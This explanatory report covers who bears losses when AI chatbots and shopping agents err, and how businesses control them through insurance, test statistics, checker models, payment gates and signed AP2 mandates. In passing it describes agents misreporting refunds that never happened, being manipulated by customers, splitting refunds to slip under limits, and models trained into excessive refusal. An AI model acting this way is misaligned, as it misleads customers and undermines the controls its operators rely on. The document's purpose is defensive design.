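If a consumer's own AI agent makes the mistake, the consumer bears the loss by default. Under OpenAI's terms for Dots, its personal agents, "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." The user must also give the agent suitable guidance on purchases, monitor the account and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might find a term that puts all responsibility on the user unconscionable and refuse to enforce it.

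The user may then turn to her bank. American law limits a consumer's liability for *unauthorised* payments, in the case of a credit card to $50. For debit cards and bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act defines an unauthorised payment by three conditions:

- Someone other than the consumer started it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer got no benefit from it.

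However, if the consumer gave someone her card or login, that person's payments count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them.

Congress wrote this definition with thieves and relatives in mind, and it fits an AI agent badly. If the agent is a tool, the consumer started the payment herself. If a court treated the agent like another person, the exception would apply because she gave it her card details. Either way she would probably lose, even if the agent ignored her spending limit. She would have a better case if she had told the bank to cancel the agent's access before the purchase, or if a criminal had taken control of the agent. The rule for credit cards also depends on whether the card's user had apparent authority, which again depends on what a seller could infer from an order that looked like any other.

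Under British law, who bears the loss depends on whether the payer consented to the payment. The man who told his agent to spend at most £100 on a jacket and got one for £160 can say that he consented only to a payment of up to £100. His bank can reply that he connected the card to the agent and that the payment passed every security check. No leading case settles which of them is right, although a signed record of what he approved would make the dispute easier to resolve.

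He may not need to win that argument, because British and EU consumers can cancel most online purchases of goods within fourteen days of delivery without giving a reason. He can return the jacket and get his £160 back, perhaps less the return postage. This right doesn't cover hotel bookings for fixed dates, concert tickets or goods made to order, so an agent's mistake with those is more expensive.

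A *chargeback* is another way to reverse a card payment. The cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank under the card network's rules, usually because of fraud or because the goods never arrived or were not as described. None of these grounds applies when an agent orders the wrong jacket from an honest seller, since the seller delivered what the agent ordered. If the bank accepts a fraud claim anyway, the seller loses the payment and perhaps the jacket.

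The card networks can change these categories without waiting for a legislature. Patel (2026) suggests in *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction* that card networks and payment processors may shape this market before courts or regulators do, if they decide that some kinds of delegated purchase are too risky or too hard to dispute fairly. A network could, for example, make the merchant bear the loss unless the order came with proof of the user's spending limit. Few merchants have a reason to ask for that proof now, but such a rule would give them one.

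### What insurers cover in 2026

An insurer may pay part of what the deployer can't recover from its suppliers, depending on the type of policy and the type of harm. Most businesses have *commercial general liability* insurance, which covers bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, three optional exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers in January 2026. The first removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The second, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate part of the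 policy that deals with products.

These exclusions make little difference to a false refund policy, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a customer's purely financial loss. They matter much more to a company whose model accuses someone of fraud, as Google's did in the Munich case. The forms define generative AI as a learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A rule-based chatbot shouldn't meet this definition, so its owner may keep cover that a competitor using a language model loses.

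A deployer seeking cover for financial losses would turn to *errors and omissions* insurance, which pays for mistakes in a company's professional services. For this type of insurance, the insurer Berkley has introduced a far broader exclusion. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it removes cover for the use or development of AI, including communications created with it, and for failing to notice that a third party's content came from AI. The exclusion would almost certainly apply to a support chatbot built on a language model.

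It is unclear how many policies contain such exclusions. A founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the January forms immediately. In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many had done so. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, had seen more insurers file for permission to use the forms but knew of no leading case on how courts would interpret them. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover a chatbot's mistake.

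Specialist insurers have started to cover losses that other insurers exclude. Testudo's policy is meant to pay for a third party's financial loss from misstatements in AI outputs, and Testudo gives customer service chatbots as an example of what its buyers use. Testudo designed the policy for deployers, and at launch it excluded firms that develop AI products or sell them as a service.

Armilla, a start-up that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers legal costs and damages when an AI tool underperforms. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports Armilla's view that its policy would have applied to Air Canada's chatbot if the chatbot had performed well below expectations. But a language model that gives one false answer in a thousand may be performing as expected, and the deployer would then have to pay for the resulting loss itself. In February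 2026, Armilla raised its maximum cover to $25 million per organisation, according to FFNews' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026).

The legal basis of the customer's claim can also affect whether the insurer pays. Liability policies often exclude obligations that the insured took on by contract, so an insurer might pay damages for a careless statement but refuse to pay if a court held that the same statement was a term of the sale. Many policies exclude payments made without the insurer's consent. A dealer that honours its chatbot's offer because it wants to avoid bad publicity, as BMW Toronto did, may therefore be unable to recover the loss from its insurer.

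The retailer with two thousand customers might also have a deductible of $25,000 for each claim. Each customer's $200 is far below that, so the insurer would pay nothing unless the policy treats all the refunds as a single claim arising from the same error. In that case, the insurer would pay up to $375,000.

### Settling the risk in advance

Businesses whose systems trade with each other can agree in advance who bears the loss. The European Law Institute (ELI), a private body that drafts model laws, is preparing contract terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft published on 28 May, which the institute has not yet approved. The terms could be included in a contract between two firms or in the rules of an online marketplace.

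The draft starts from the principle that a party bears the legal effects of what its own system does, then offers four ways to deal with an "unexpected outcome".

| Option | When the party using the system is released | Who mostly bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | Automatically | The other party |
| B | If it objects promptly and the other party agrees | The party using the system |
| C | Automatically, but it must give prompt notice, and it may choose to be bound | The other party |
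| D | Only if it gives prompt notice | The other party, until the time for notice runs out |

The parties also choose whether to judge an outcome "unexpected" by limits written into the contract, by what both of them could reasonably expect, or by the limits that the user gave its own system. The last standard is risky for the other side, which may never have seen those limits. Unlike Article 8 of the UN model law, options A, C and D can release a party even if the other side had no reason to know that the outcome was unexpected.

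Options C and D also let a party keep deals that turn out well and reject those that turn out badly. Suppose a wholesaler tells its agent to pay at most $10 a box for gloves, and the agent buys 1,000 boxes at $12. If the market price has risen to $15 by the next morning, the wholesaler keeps the order and is $3,000 better off. If it has fallen to $8, the wholesaler gives notice and avoids a loss of $4,000. The seller can't do the same. Requiring prompt notice reduces this advantage, but a few hours may be enough when prices move quickly. A seller should therefore insist on option B, or on a limit that both sides can see.

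The draft partly addresses carelessness with a separate term in which each party guarantees that it has set up its system in line with the contract. A wholesaler that typed in the wrong limit would break that guarantee. The terms bind only those who agree to them, so they give neither business a claim against its model's supplier. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner limit the terms to businesses for now, because a consumer version would have to comply with the law on unfair terms.

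### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

The economic argument about who should bear a loss goes back to *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose an error like the $400,000 refund policy has a 5% chance of happening each year, so the expected annual loss is $20,000. If an employee tests the chatbot's answers about refunds every week, at a cost of $8,000 a year, the chance falls to 1% and the expected loss to $4,000. A retailer will pay for this testing if it bears the whole loss, because $8,000 of testing saves it $16,000, but it would have no financial reason to if it could pass the whole loss on. The model provider could hardly do the testing instead, because it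 doesn't know the refund terms of every shop that uses its model.

This supports making a shop bear the loss from errors about its own terms. It is a weaker argument for the caps, because some errors are cheaper to prevent at the source. If a model tends to report refunds it never made, one improvement by the provider protects every deployer. Suppose such an improvement would reduce this retailer's risk by the same four percentage points. It would be worth $16,000 to the retailer, but it would reduce the provider's expected liability by at most $2,400 (4% of $60,000), and by nothing if the "as is" clause defeats the claim. The provider may still make the improvement to attract customers, but only if customers can tell which models make fewer such errors.

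In T-Tech's customer-service tests, the choice of model and T-Tech's own training each made a large difference to the share of flagged answers, which suggests that the model provider and the deployer can both do a lot to reduce it. But T-Tech had engineers who could retrain a model. A shop that rents a finished chatbot can do little more than correct its documents, test the answers and restrict the subjects the chatbot covers.

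A better division would leave the deployer responsible for its own policies and make the provider pay for faults that recur across many deployers, at least once the provider knows about them. OpenAI and Anthropic already divide copyright losses in a similar way. They chose the training data, which deployers can't inspect. They cover claims that an output infringes someone's rights, unless the deployer knew or should have known about the infringement.

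## Controls on what a chatbot says

The deployer usually bears most of the loss from a false commitment, so it has a strong reason to stop its chatbot from making one. Its staff can read every possible answer from a rule-based chatbot in advance, but they can only test a sample of a language model's answers and add safeguards. These safeguards miss some false answers and block some correct ones.

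### Approving every answer in advance

Suppose the shop that sold the coat has a rule-based chatbot with 300 stored answers. A lawyer who spends two minutes on each can read them all in ten hours. The sentences that state a price, a deadline or an entitlement deserve the most attention.

For each answer, the shop records the policy page it restates, who approved it and when. When someone edits the returns page, the software lists every answer tied to that page, and an employee checks them before the new page goes live. The shop can also keep the number of days in one database field that both the page and the chatbot use, so that the two can't differ. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement page, and a recorded link between the answer and the page would have prompted staff to compare them.

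The shop should also keep the old versions. If a customer complains in January about an answer from November, staff can look up the exact text she saw.

Besides reading the texts, the shop needs to test whether the chatbot matches customers' questions to the right ones. For this it needs a file of test questions with their correct answers, which it reruns after every edit. A program can also follow every branch of a flow. If the returns flow asks for one of five types of item, one of four countries and whether the customer is a member, it has 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 branches. But nobody can list every way customers might word a question, so even with a rule-based chatbot, the shop can test only a sample of wordings. If the chatbot matches a question to the wrong text, the customer still gets a sentence that a lawyer has approved, though for a different question.

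### What a clean test shows about a language model

A language model has no list of answers for the lawyer to read, but the shop can ask it questions and count the false replies. If there are none, the shop can use the *rule of three*, a statistical rule of thumb, to estimate how high the error rate could still be.

Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot answers a question falsely. The chance that *n* independent test questions produce no false answer at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

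(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the error rate were any higher, the chance of a clean test would be less than 5%.

| Test conversations without a false answer | Upper bound on the error rate | False answers this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
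| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound. But a shop that has read 3,000 test conversations without finding a mistake can't rule out 1,000 false answers in the next million. If it finds one mistake among the 3,000, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

The bound also depends on what the shop tested. If the 3,000 conversations were spread evenly over fifty subjects, only sixty concerned return periods, and the upper bound for that subject is 5%. It is therefore better to concentrate the tests on subjects where a false answer would cost money. The test questions must also resemble real ones, including those from customers who argue, and whoever reads the answers must be able to tell which are false.

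When the shop corrects one text in a rule-based chatbot, the other 299 stay as the lawyer approved them. With a language model, any answer may change when the shop rewords the instructions or the provider replaces the model, so strictly speaking the shop has to start testing again from zero. A company can automate much of the retesting, but then it relies on a program to recognise false answers.

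### Retrieval with quoted sources

Retrieval gives the model the shop's own pages to work from. The shop can also require the model to quote the sentence it relies on, and have ordinary software search for that sentence in the returns page. If the sentence isn't there, the software blocks the answer. This check takes little computation and reliably catches invented quotations.

Checking that a quotation is accurate doesn't show whether it supports the chatbot's answer. An answer might correctly quote "Members have ninety days to return any item" and then apply the ninety days to a customer who isn't a member.

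Such mismatches have been common. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a study by Wu and colleagues (2025) that automatically compared claims with their cited sources. The sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses from seven language models. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements.

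Those models are old, but newer ones still have the problem. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) compared systems that answer scientific questions and scored how faithfully each answer followed its cited passages. GPT-5.5 gave the most relevant answers but scored only 0.417 for faithfulness. A pipeline with extra steps for correcting its retrieval and citations scored 0.758. Those steps made no statistically significant difference, however, so a company can't assume that adding them would raise a system's score that much.

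When the retrieved documents were of mixed quality, the leading models answered mostly from what they had learned in training. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that a model may do this and then add a citation that looks plausible. A scientific answer produced this way may still be correct despite the wrong citation, but when a shop's chatbot states a return period from training, it is more likely to give the period that other shops offer.

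A quotation check also misses omissions. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) reports problems in 60 of 368 answers that a language model gave to people's questions about the privacy policies of online services. Only five answers contained invented information, while twelve left out something relevant that was in the policy. If a shop's chatbot quotes the thirty-day rule but leaves out the exception for sale items, the customer is misled even though the quotation is accurate.

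T-Tech's tests showed that better retrieval alone won't solve this. Quotations are more useful if the customer can see them. If a shop displays the quoted sentence from its returns page directly above the chatbot's answer, customers can easily notice when the two contradict each other, which is harder with only a link to the page.

### Declining to answer

A chatbot can also reply that it doesn't know and offer to transfer the customer to a person. The shop can ask for this in the model's instructions or choose a model whose developers have trained it to decline questions it can't answer.

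Instructions are the easiest control to apply, but telling a model to decline when information is missing does little if the information is present and wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports this failure in small models with retrieval. For example, if the search returns last year's Christmas promotion, the model has a page that answers the question and no apparent reason to decline.

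Instructions may also add little to a system that already works fairly well. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* reports several rounds of changes to a model's prompt, each tested by replaying the same 200 conversations. Telling the model to match questions to answers more directly raised the share of correct replies from 89.8% to 92.4%. A later warning against unsupported claims raised it only to 92.6%, and the share of conversations without any error did not change.

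Training has a larger effect, but it can make a model decline to answer far too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) put 1,000 questions to models that had been trained to decline. Answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for one model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for a larger one. Much of the fall came from questions that other models answered correctly. *DeclineCraft* concludes that this training makes a model decline more often without improving the trade-off between answering and declining.

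Those figures probably overstate the drawback for a shop. The two models had learned to decline whenever the retrieved documents didn't contain the answer, but the test also gave credit for correct answers from a model's general knowledge. A shop doesn't want a chatbot to state its return period from general knowledge, so many of the refusals that lowered the models' scores would have been right at a help desk.

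A company can sometimes reduce a model's errors without making it answer fewer questions. T-Tech did this with its own training, but few shops can afford to do the same.

### A second model that checks the answers

A company can have another language model read each draft before the customer sees it. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) includes instructions for such a checker. The checker receives the service policy, the customer's question and the draft reply, and looks for invented or outdated facts, replies that don't address the question, and procedures that sound coherent but conflict with how the business works.

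A checker asked only to find mistakes can easily overlook one. *PolicyGuard* (2026) therefore turns the policy into a checklist. The checker must mark every requirement as met or not met, and in the strict version a single unmet requirement blocks the customer-service system's planned action. The checker may rely only on facts that the company's own systems confirm, so a customer can't pass the check by insisting that she is a member. *PolicyGuard* checks actions, but a shop could use the same kind of list for promises, with items such as "the customer's account shows a membership" and "the item is not on sale".

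A checker that flags every loose phrase would make the chatbot useless. *HalluDetect* (2025), which examines consumer-law chatbots, handles this in two steps. One prompt lists possible false statements, then another gives each a severity score and a reason, and the system keeps only the serious ones. It ignores a friendly offer of further help but should flag a wrong telephone number for a consumer court.

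Ordinary code is more predictable than a second model, and *interwhen* (2026) uses a language model to translate a written policy into code before the system goes live. Engineers can then test the code or have a computer prove that it matches a formal specification. But a language model also wrote the specification, and the proof doesn't show that the specification matches the policy. A rule like "returns within thirty days" is easy to express in code, but "prioritize customer satisfaction", one of the paper's examples of an informal guideline, is not.

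Checking helps least when the checker has the same weaknesses as the model it checks. In T-Tech's tests, for example, GPT-5.5 did only slightly better when it reviewed its own drafts. A different model may help, but if both models use the same outdated returns page, the checker will miss any wrong number that came from it.

A company can test its checker by planting false answers among real ones. If the checker catches 180 out of 200, its catch rate is about 90%, give or take four percentage points. This estimate will be too high if the planted errors are cruder than the model's own.

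### Fifty thousand questions about shop policy

Suppose customers ask a shop's language model 50,000 questions about the shop's policies in a year, and it answers 0.5% of them falsely. The shop adds a checker that catches 90% of the false answers but also blocks 2% of the correct ones. A competitor's rule-based chatbot has one wrong stored answer, which it gives to 2.5% of its customers' 50,000 questions.

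| | Language model alone | Language model with checker | Rule-based chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers that reach customers | 250 | 25 | 1,250 |
| Correct answers blocked | 0 | 995 | 0 |
| Are the false answers alike? | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes |
| What finds them | Reading many conversations | Reading many more conversations | Reading one text |

The checker blocks 1,220 answers, of which only 225 (18%) are false. An employee who spends five minutes on each blocked answer would need about 100 hours a year. This may be worthwhile, but the employee will soon notice that about four in five blocked answers are correct, and may start approving them without reading them properly.

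The 25 false answers that get through are hard to find because they are scattered among 48,780 answers that passed the check. An employee would have to read nearly 2,000 answers, on average, to find one. The shop will probably learn about the false answers from customers who want what the chatbot promised.

If nobody reviews it, the competitor's rule-based chatbot does fifty times as much damage as the language model and checker. But someone who reads its texts carefully can find the wrong one and remove it with a single edit. If the competitor compares its texts with its policies every week, a newly wrong text produces only about 24 false answers before someone corrects it, roughly as many as the language model and checker let through in a year. The advantage of a rule-based chatbot therefore depends on its owner reading the texts.

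The figure of 25 is also correct only if the checker catches every kind of error equally well. Suppose 100 of the 250 false answers come from an outdated page that the checker treats as correct. It misses all of those and 10% of the other 150, so 115 false answers reach customers. A company with a language model therefore still needs to manage its documents as the rule-based approach requires, with an owner, a date and a review for every page the model reads.

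### Approved wording chosen by a model

A company can have a language model read each customer's question and choose an answer from an approved list written by people. The software then displays that answer word for word. This is most useful for statements that commit the company, such as prices, deadlines, refunds and guarantees. The model can still write the greeting or ask which item the customer means.

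Restricting a chatbot to a list of approved texts limits what the company can end up promising. If no approved text mentions ninety days, the chatbot can't offer ninety days, however long the customer argues. The worst it can do is give a customer the most generous text on the list when she doesn't qualify for it.

Choosing the wrong text is still a serious risk. *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge whether an approved answer fits a question. The researchers collected 10,020 questions with verified answers and generated 82,606 customer queries from them. Half of the queries meant the same as the original question, and the rest were near misses that shared its topic but had a different purpose. For example, a customer might ask about exchanging a coat when the stored answer is about refunds. The system should refuse to answer near misses.

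| Who judges the match | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | about 78% |
| Majority vote of five small models | 49.2% | about 73% |
| Trained combination of the five models | 13.9% | about 56% |
| Debate between models | 1.1% | about 7% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the paper's precision and F1 scores. GPT-5 accepted most of the near misses. Debate, in which models explain their judgements and another model draws a conclusion, almost eliminated wrong matches, but only by refusing nearly everything. Hong and colleagues' method learns which of the five models to trust for each kind of question. It is the best compromise in the table, but it still turned away more than four in ten customers whose question had an approved answer.

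Half of the test questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't predict how often a real shop's chatbot would go wrong. They do show that fixed wording replaces invented policies with real ones that don't apply, so customers can still get false answers. A rule-based chatbot has the same fault when it sends a customer to the wrong flow. A shop can reduce the risk by writing each text so that it is true even when it reaches the wrong person. For example, "Loyalty members have ninety days to return an item, and everyone else has thirty" is safer than "You have ninety days".

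Someone also has to write and update the list of answers. A customer with an unusual question will get no answer until an employee adds one, whereas a model that writes its own answers would have given a response, though possibly a wrong one.

### Fixed flows around a language model

A *hybrid* system can combine several of these controls. Ordinary code sets the order of the steps, and a language model makes limited choices within them. One well-documented example is a financial platform's customer-service system, described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*.

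When a customer writes, a language model identifies the kind of request and rewords it for searching. The software then searches the company's list of frequently asked questions. At the same time, it reads permitted details of the customer's account and looks for rules that apply to them. Based on the results, a language model selects an entry from the list, asks the customer for more information, or hands the conversation to a person. If it selects an entry, the software looks up the stored reply. Code outside the model limits how often it can ask for clarification and controls when a handover is allowed.

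The language model's part in this is small but valuable. In a test with 309 questions, the search software found the right entry among its top fifty results 97% of the time, but ranked it first only 56% of the time. The language model read the leading candidates and chose the right one 81% of the time. Replacing the model with GPT-4o changed this by less than one percentage point. But in a later test of only 200 conversations, better ranking software and further training of the model that makes the final choice raised the number of fully correct conversations from 173 (86.5%) to 185 (92.5%).

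The platform's previous system relied on retrieval alone. After the change, reviewers examined 1,508 conversations from each system and judged 89.52% of the hybrid system's to be accurate, compared with 79.00% of the old system's. The company did not assign customers to the two systems at random, so differences in the questions they asked may explain part of the gap. The hybrid system still mishandled about 158 conversations, though that count includes unhelpful replies as well as false ones.

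Firms have practical reasons to return to fixed flows after trying freer systems. Retrieval alone may ignore a rule that depends on the customer's account, such as a block on withdrawals. A strict rule-based system, by contrast, applies a rule whenever its trigger appears, even if the customer is asking about something else. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, according to Hong and colleagues, regulations also require people to validate the answers, which is possible only if someone can list those answers.

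A fixed flow also shows staff which part to repair. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a log for each request with the search results, the rules that applied and the model's final choice. If the right entry was missing from the results, staff add it or improve the search. If it was there and the model chose another, engineers use the case to train the model. They replay old conversations before any change goes live, much as a company with a rule-based chatbot reruns its test questions.

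The software has an option to wrap the stored reply in a summary written by the language model, and this summary can bring back the errors that the stored reply was meant to prevent. A company that wants the protection of approved wording should switch this option off for any answer that commits the company to something.

T-Tech reduced its errors by moving away from written procedures, so fixed flows don't always make a chatbot more accurate. The main advantage of a hybrid is that the company can say in advance what its chatbot might promise.

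### Handing the conversation to a person

All of these controls sometimes leave the customer without an answer, and a person then needs to help. A company can transfer the customer to a person when the checker blocks a reply, when no approved text fits, or when the customer asks about an exception to the rules. It should also transfer customers who question an answer about money, because a model that has made something up may well repeat it.

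The employee has to see what the chatbot has already said. Otherwise she may explain the thirty-day limit to a customer who bought a coat because the chatbot had promised ninety days. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, staff see the customer's question, the chatbot's attempted reply and the entries it considered, and they can mark the correct entry for later training.

Handing a conversation to human staff moves the risk of error to them, since they make mistakes too. But they can look at the customer's account, ask a manager and decide whether to make an exception. If an employee with the necessary authority grants ninety days, the company has decided to commit to that period, so the promise is no longer false.

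Handovers to humans cost money, which gives companies a reason to make them difficult. Vendors' pricing can strengthen or weaken that incentive. *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes handovers cheaper for the deployer, but it also means Zendesk earns more when its software finishes the conversation without a human.

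### California's right to reach a human

From 1 January 2027, large companies in California must let customers ask for a person. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) introduced the law, Assembly Bill 1609, as the "Right to Human Customer Service Act", with support from a communications workers' union. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026.

According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the United States, and customers whose account address is in California. On every platform where such a business offers customer service, it must provide a simple way to request a human during its regular business hours. A menu option or a commonly understood phrase is enough. The business must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

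- Connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes.
- Give her a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will contact her.

Once a customer has reached a person, the business must also try not to keep her waiting more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The 15-minute limit for connecting her to a person doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A business without a telephone line doesn't have to set one up if customers can promptly reach a person in another way.

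The law also forbids these businesses from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, and requires a clear disclosure if a reasonable customer would probably be misled. Its definition of a chatbot covers only AI systems with "adaptive, human-like responses", which leaves out most rule-based chatbots. The right to reach a person applies more broadly, to all of a business's customer service platforms, whatever software they use.

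The legislature weakened the bill considerably before passing it. Earlier versions, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), required human support within five minutes and a complaint process for customers who couldn't reach anyone. Business groups objected to fixed limits even after lawmakers had relaxed them. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in a letter for a coalition of these groups that cumulative time limits could lead to "incomplete or inaccurate resolutions" in complex cases. A rushed employee may give a careless answer, but the final text allows an appointment on the next business day, which removes much of the pressure.

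A business meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable" methods designed to comply. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who never reaches anyone can't sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies and certain regulated utility services. It also exempts services with a free option that users can pay to upgrade, so many apps with a free version may fall outside it.

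The law could affect how companies build hybrid systems. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, a customer's request for a person doesn't automatically trigger a handover, because code first checks whether one is appropriate at that point in the conversation. A large business using this design in California would have to make sure the code didn't override a customer's plain request. An earlier California law for food delivery platforms gives customers a right to reach a person only if the automated system can't resolve their problem, according to Restaurant Dive.

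Under AB 1609, a customer has to ask for a person to reach one. That helps someone who keeps getting useless replies, but a customer whom the chatbot has wrongly told she has ninety days to return a coat thinks her question is settled and has no reason to ask. The company has to catch the false answer itself. If it doesn't, having offered her a person is no excuse, because the statute leaves all duties under other laws in place.

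## Controls on what an AI agent can do

An AI agent can pay a mistaken refund before anyone reads the conversation, but its actions are easier to control than its statements. A chatbot can word the same promise in countless ways, but a refund command always has an order number, a recipient and an amount, which ordinary software can check before the refund is paid.

The usual design separates proposing an action from carrying it out. The language model writes a command such as "refund £180 on order 4417", but it has no password for the payment system. The command goes to a *gate*, ordinary code that checks it against the shop's rules and either carries it out or rejects it. Some customers try to manipulate agents, but the gate still enforces its limits if the model writes a command that exceeds them.

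### One refund from request to record

Suppose the shop's agent can refund up to £50 on its own, and an employee must approve anything larger. On day twelve, a customer writes that her £180 coat doesn't fit, and the model proposes a refund.

The gate first checks the customer's identity, using the account she has logged in to, not a name she typed. It then confirms that the order belongs to that account. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, has a similar check in its simulated companies. If the model names a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the software returns the error "payment not found".

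The gate then checks eligibility. It reads the delivery date from the order database, counts twelve days since delivery, and confirms that the coat was not a sale item and that the shop has not already refunded it. But companies don't put every rule into code. In the simulated airline that Yao and colleagues built, the free baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the model enters, so the airline depends on the model to apply the rule correctly every time.

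The gate takes the refund amount from the order, not from the model. Because £180 is above the limit, the gate sends the request to an employee, along with the conversation and the rule that applies. Her approval covers only this refund. If the model then proposes £210, the gate requires a new approval from her.

After she approves, the gate sends the command to the payment system, which may not accurately report what it did. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the simulated company software of *τ^τ-Bench*, a newer test, including changes that succeed but appear to time out. An agent that tried again after such a fault would refund the customer twice, paying £360 in total. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference, so that the payment system ignores a second command with the same reference.

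When the payment goes through, the gate fills in a prewritten message from the payment system's record: "We refunded £180.00 to your card on 14 January." The model doesn't write this message, because models sometimes report refunds that never happened. If the employee is still deciding, the customer gets another prewritten message saying that a colleague will review her request.

Finally, the gate logs the customer's request, the model's proposed command, the version of the returns rule, the name of the employee who approved the refund, the payment reference and the exact text the customer received.

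### Errors that pass through the gate

*Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they run, uses the term *silent failure* for a wrong action that appears to succeed. Because the agent sees no error message, it continues and may build further steps on the mistake. The paper recommends lightweight checks that turn these errors into visible failures, from which the agent can recover.

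A gate catches only the errors its rules describe. If the customer bought two coats at £180 and the model refunds the wrong one, the refund still passes the checks on identity, date and amount. The shop could prevent this by showing her the item and asking her to confirm it.

Stricter rules also block more legitimate actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study of formal rules for agents in which generic rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Rules written for one shop's refunds should raise fewer false alarms, but the shop needs to count the valid requests they reject as well as the bad ones they stop.

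A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. If the agent wrongly pays 2,000 customers £50 each, the shop loses £100,000 even though no payment exceeds the limit. The agent could also split the £180 into four refunds of £45. The gate therefore has to add up the refunds on each order, and stop further refunds when the day's total is unusually high.

### Limited authority for a shopping agent

When an agent buys for a consumer, the consumer is the one who needs protection. The man who wants a jacket for at most £100 could write that limit in his instructions, but he would depend on the model to follow it. It is safer to give the agent a *narrow credential*, such as a virtual card number that works once, expires the next day and has a £100 limit. The card would block a £160 purchase, but it would not stop the agent from paying £95 for the wrong jacket.

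A confirmation step covers that case, because the man sees the jacket and the price before he pays. The Future of Privacy Forum also lists alerts and limits on purchase size among providers' precautions. But people who have to confirm every small step stop reading what they are confirming. In *Delegating to Machines*, a 2026 presentation for privacy professionals, Mathews, Radke and colleagues warn of this fatigue and ask when a platform should require stronger proof that a human approved, such as a fingerprint or a press of a physical button. Confirming only the final purchase, with the item and total on one screen, would avoid most of the fatigue.

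Neither precaution shows the seller that the man approved the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to do so with a *mandate*, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the record.

### How a signed mandate works

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The *Checkout Mandate* shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific items, and the *Payment Mandate* shows the firm that supplies the payment details that the agent may pay for them. Both refer to the same checkout, which is the merchant's signed record of the purchase.

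If the user is present, the agent collects the merchant's checkout and passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code, not a language model. The user reads the checkout there and signs.

If he is away, he signs *open mandates* in advance, which set constraints such as a maximum price and name the agent's signing key. The specification recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. Once the agent has found a jacket, it signs *closed mandates* for that exact purchase, and the merchant's software checks the purchase against every constraint. If the jacket were £160, the software would refuse the purchase and send the agent a signed receipt with the error.

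AP2 requires these checks to be done in ordinary code, and treats a shopping agent run by a language model as a "potential attacker". But it still relies on the agent to follow one rule, which is not to present the same open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. An agent that broke this rule could buy two jackets on one permission. Two merchants who don't share information might each see a valid mandate, so the firm supplying the payment details is better placed to notice the second purchase.

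### What a mandate can and can't prove

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what the merchant offered and at what price, what limits someone signed, and whether the purchase stayed within them. That would settle much of the argument about the £160 jacket, because a seller who had received a mandate for £100 could hardly claim to have believed the agent could spend more.

A mandate can't show that its limits match what the user wanted. The agent interprets the user's request before drafting the limits, and AP2 doesn't cover that interpretation. If the user said "at most £100", but the agent wrote £200 and the user signed without reading, the record supports the seller. Software also can't enforce a requirement, such as "waterproof", if nobody turned it into a constraint.

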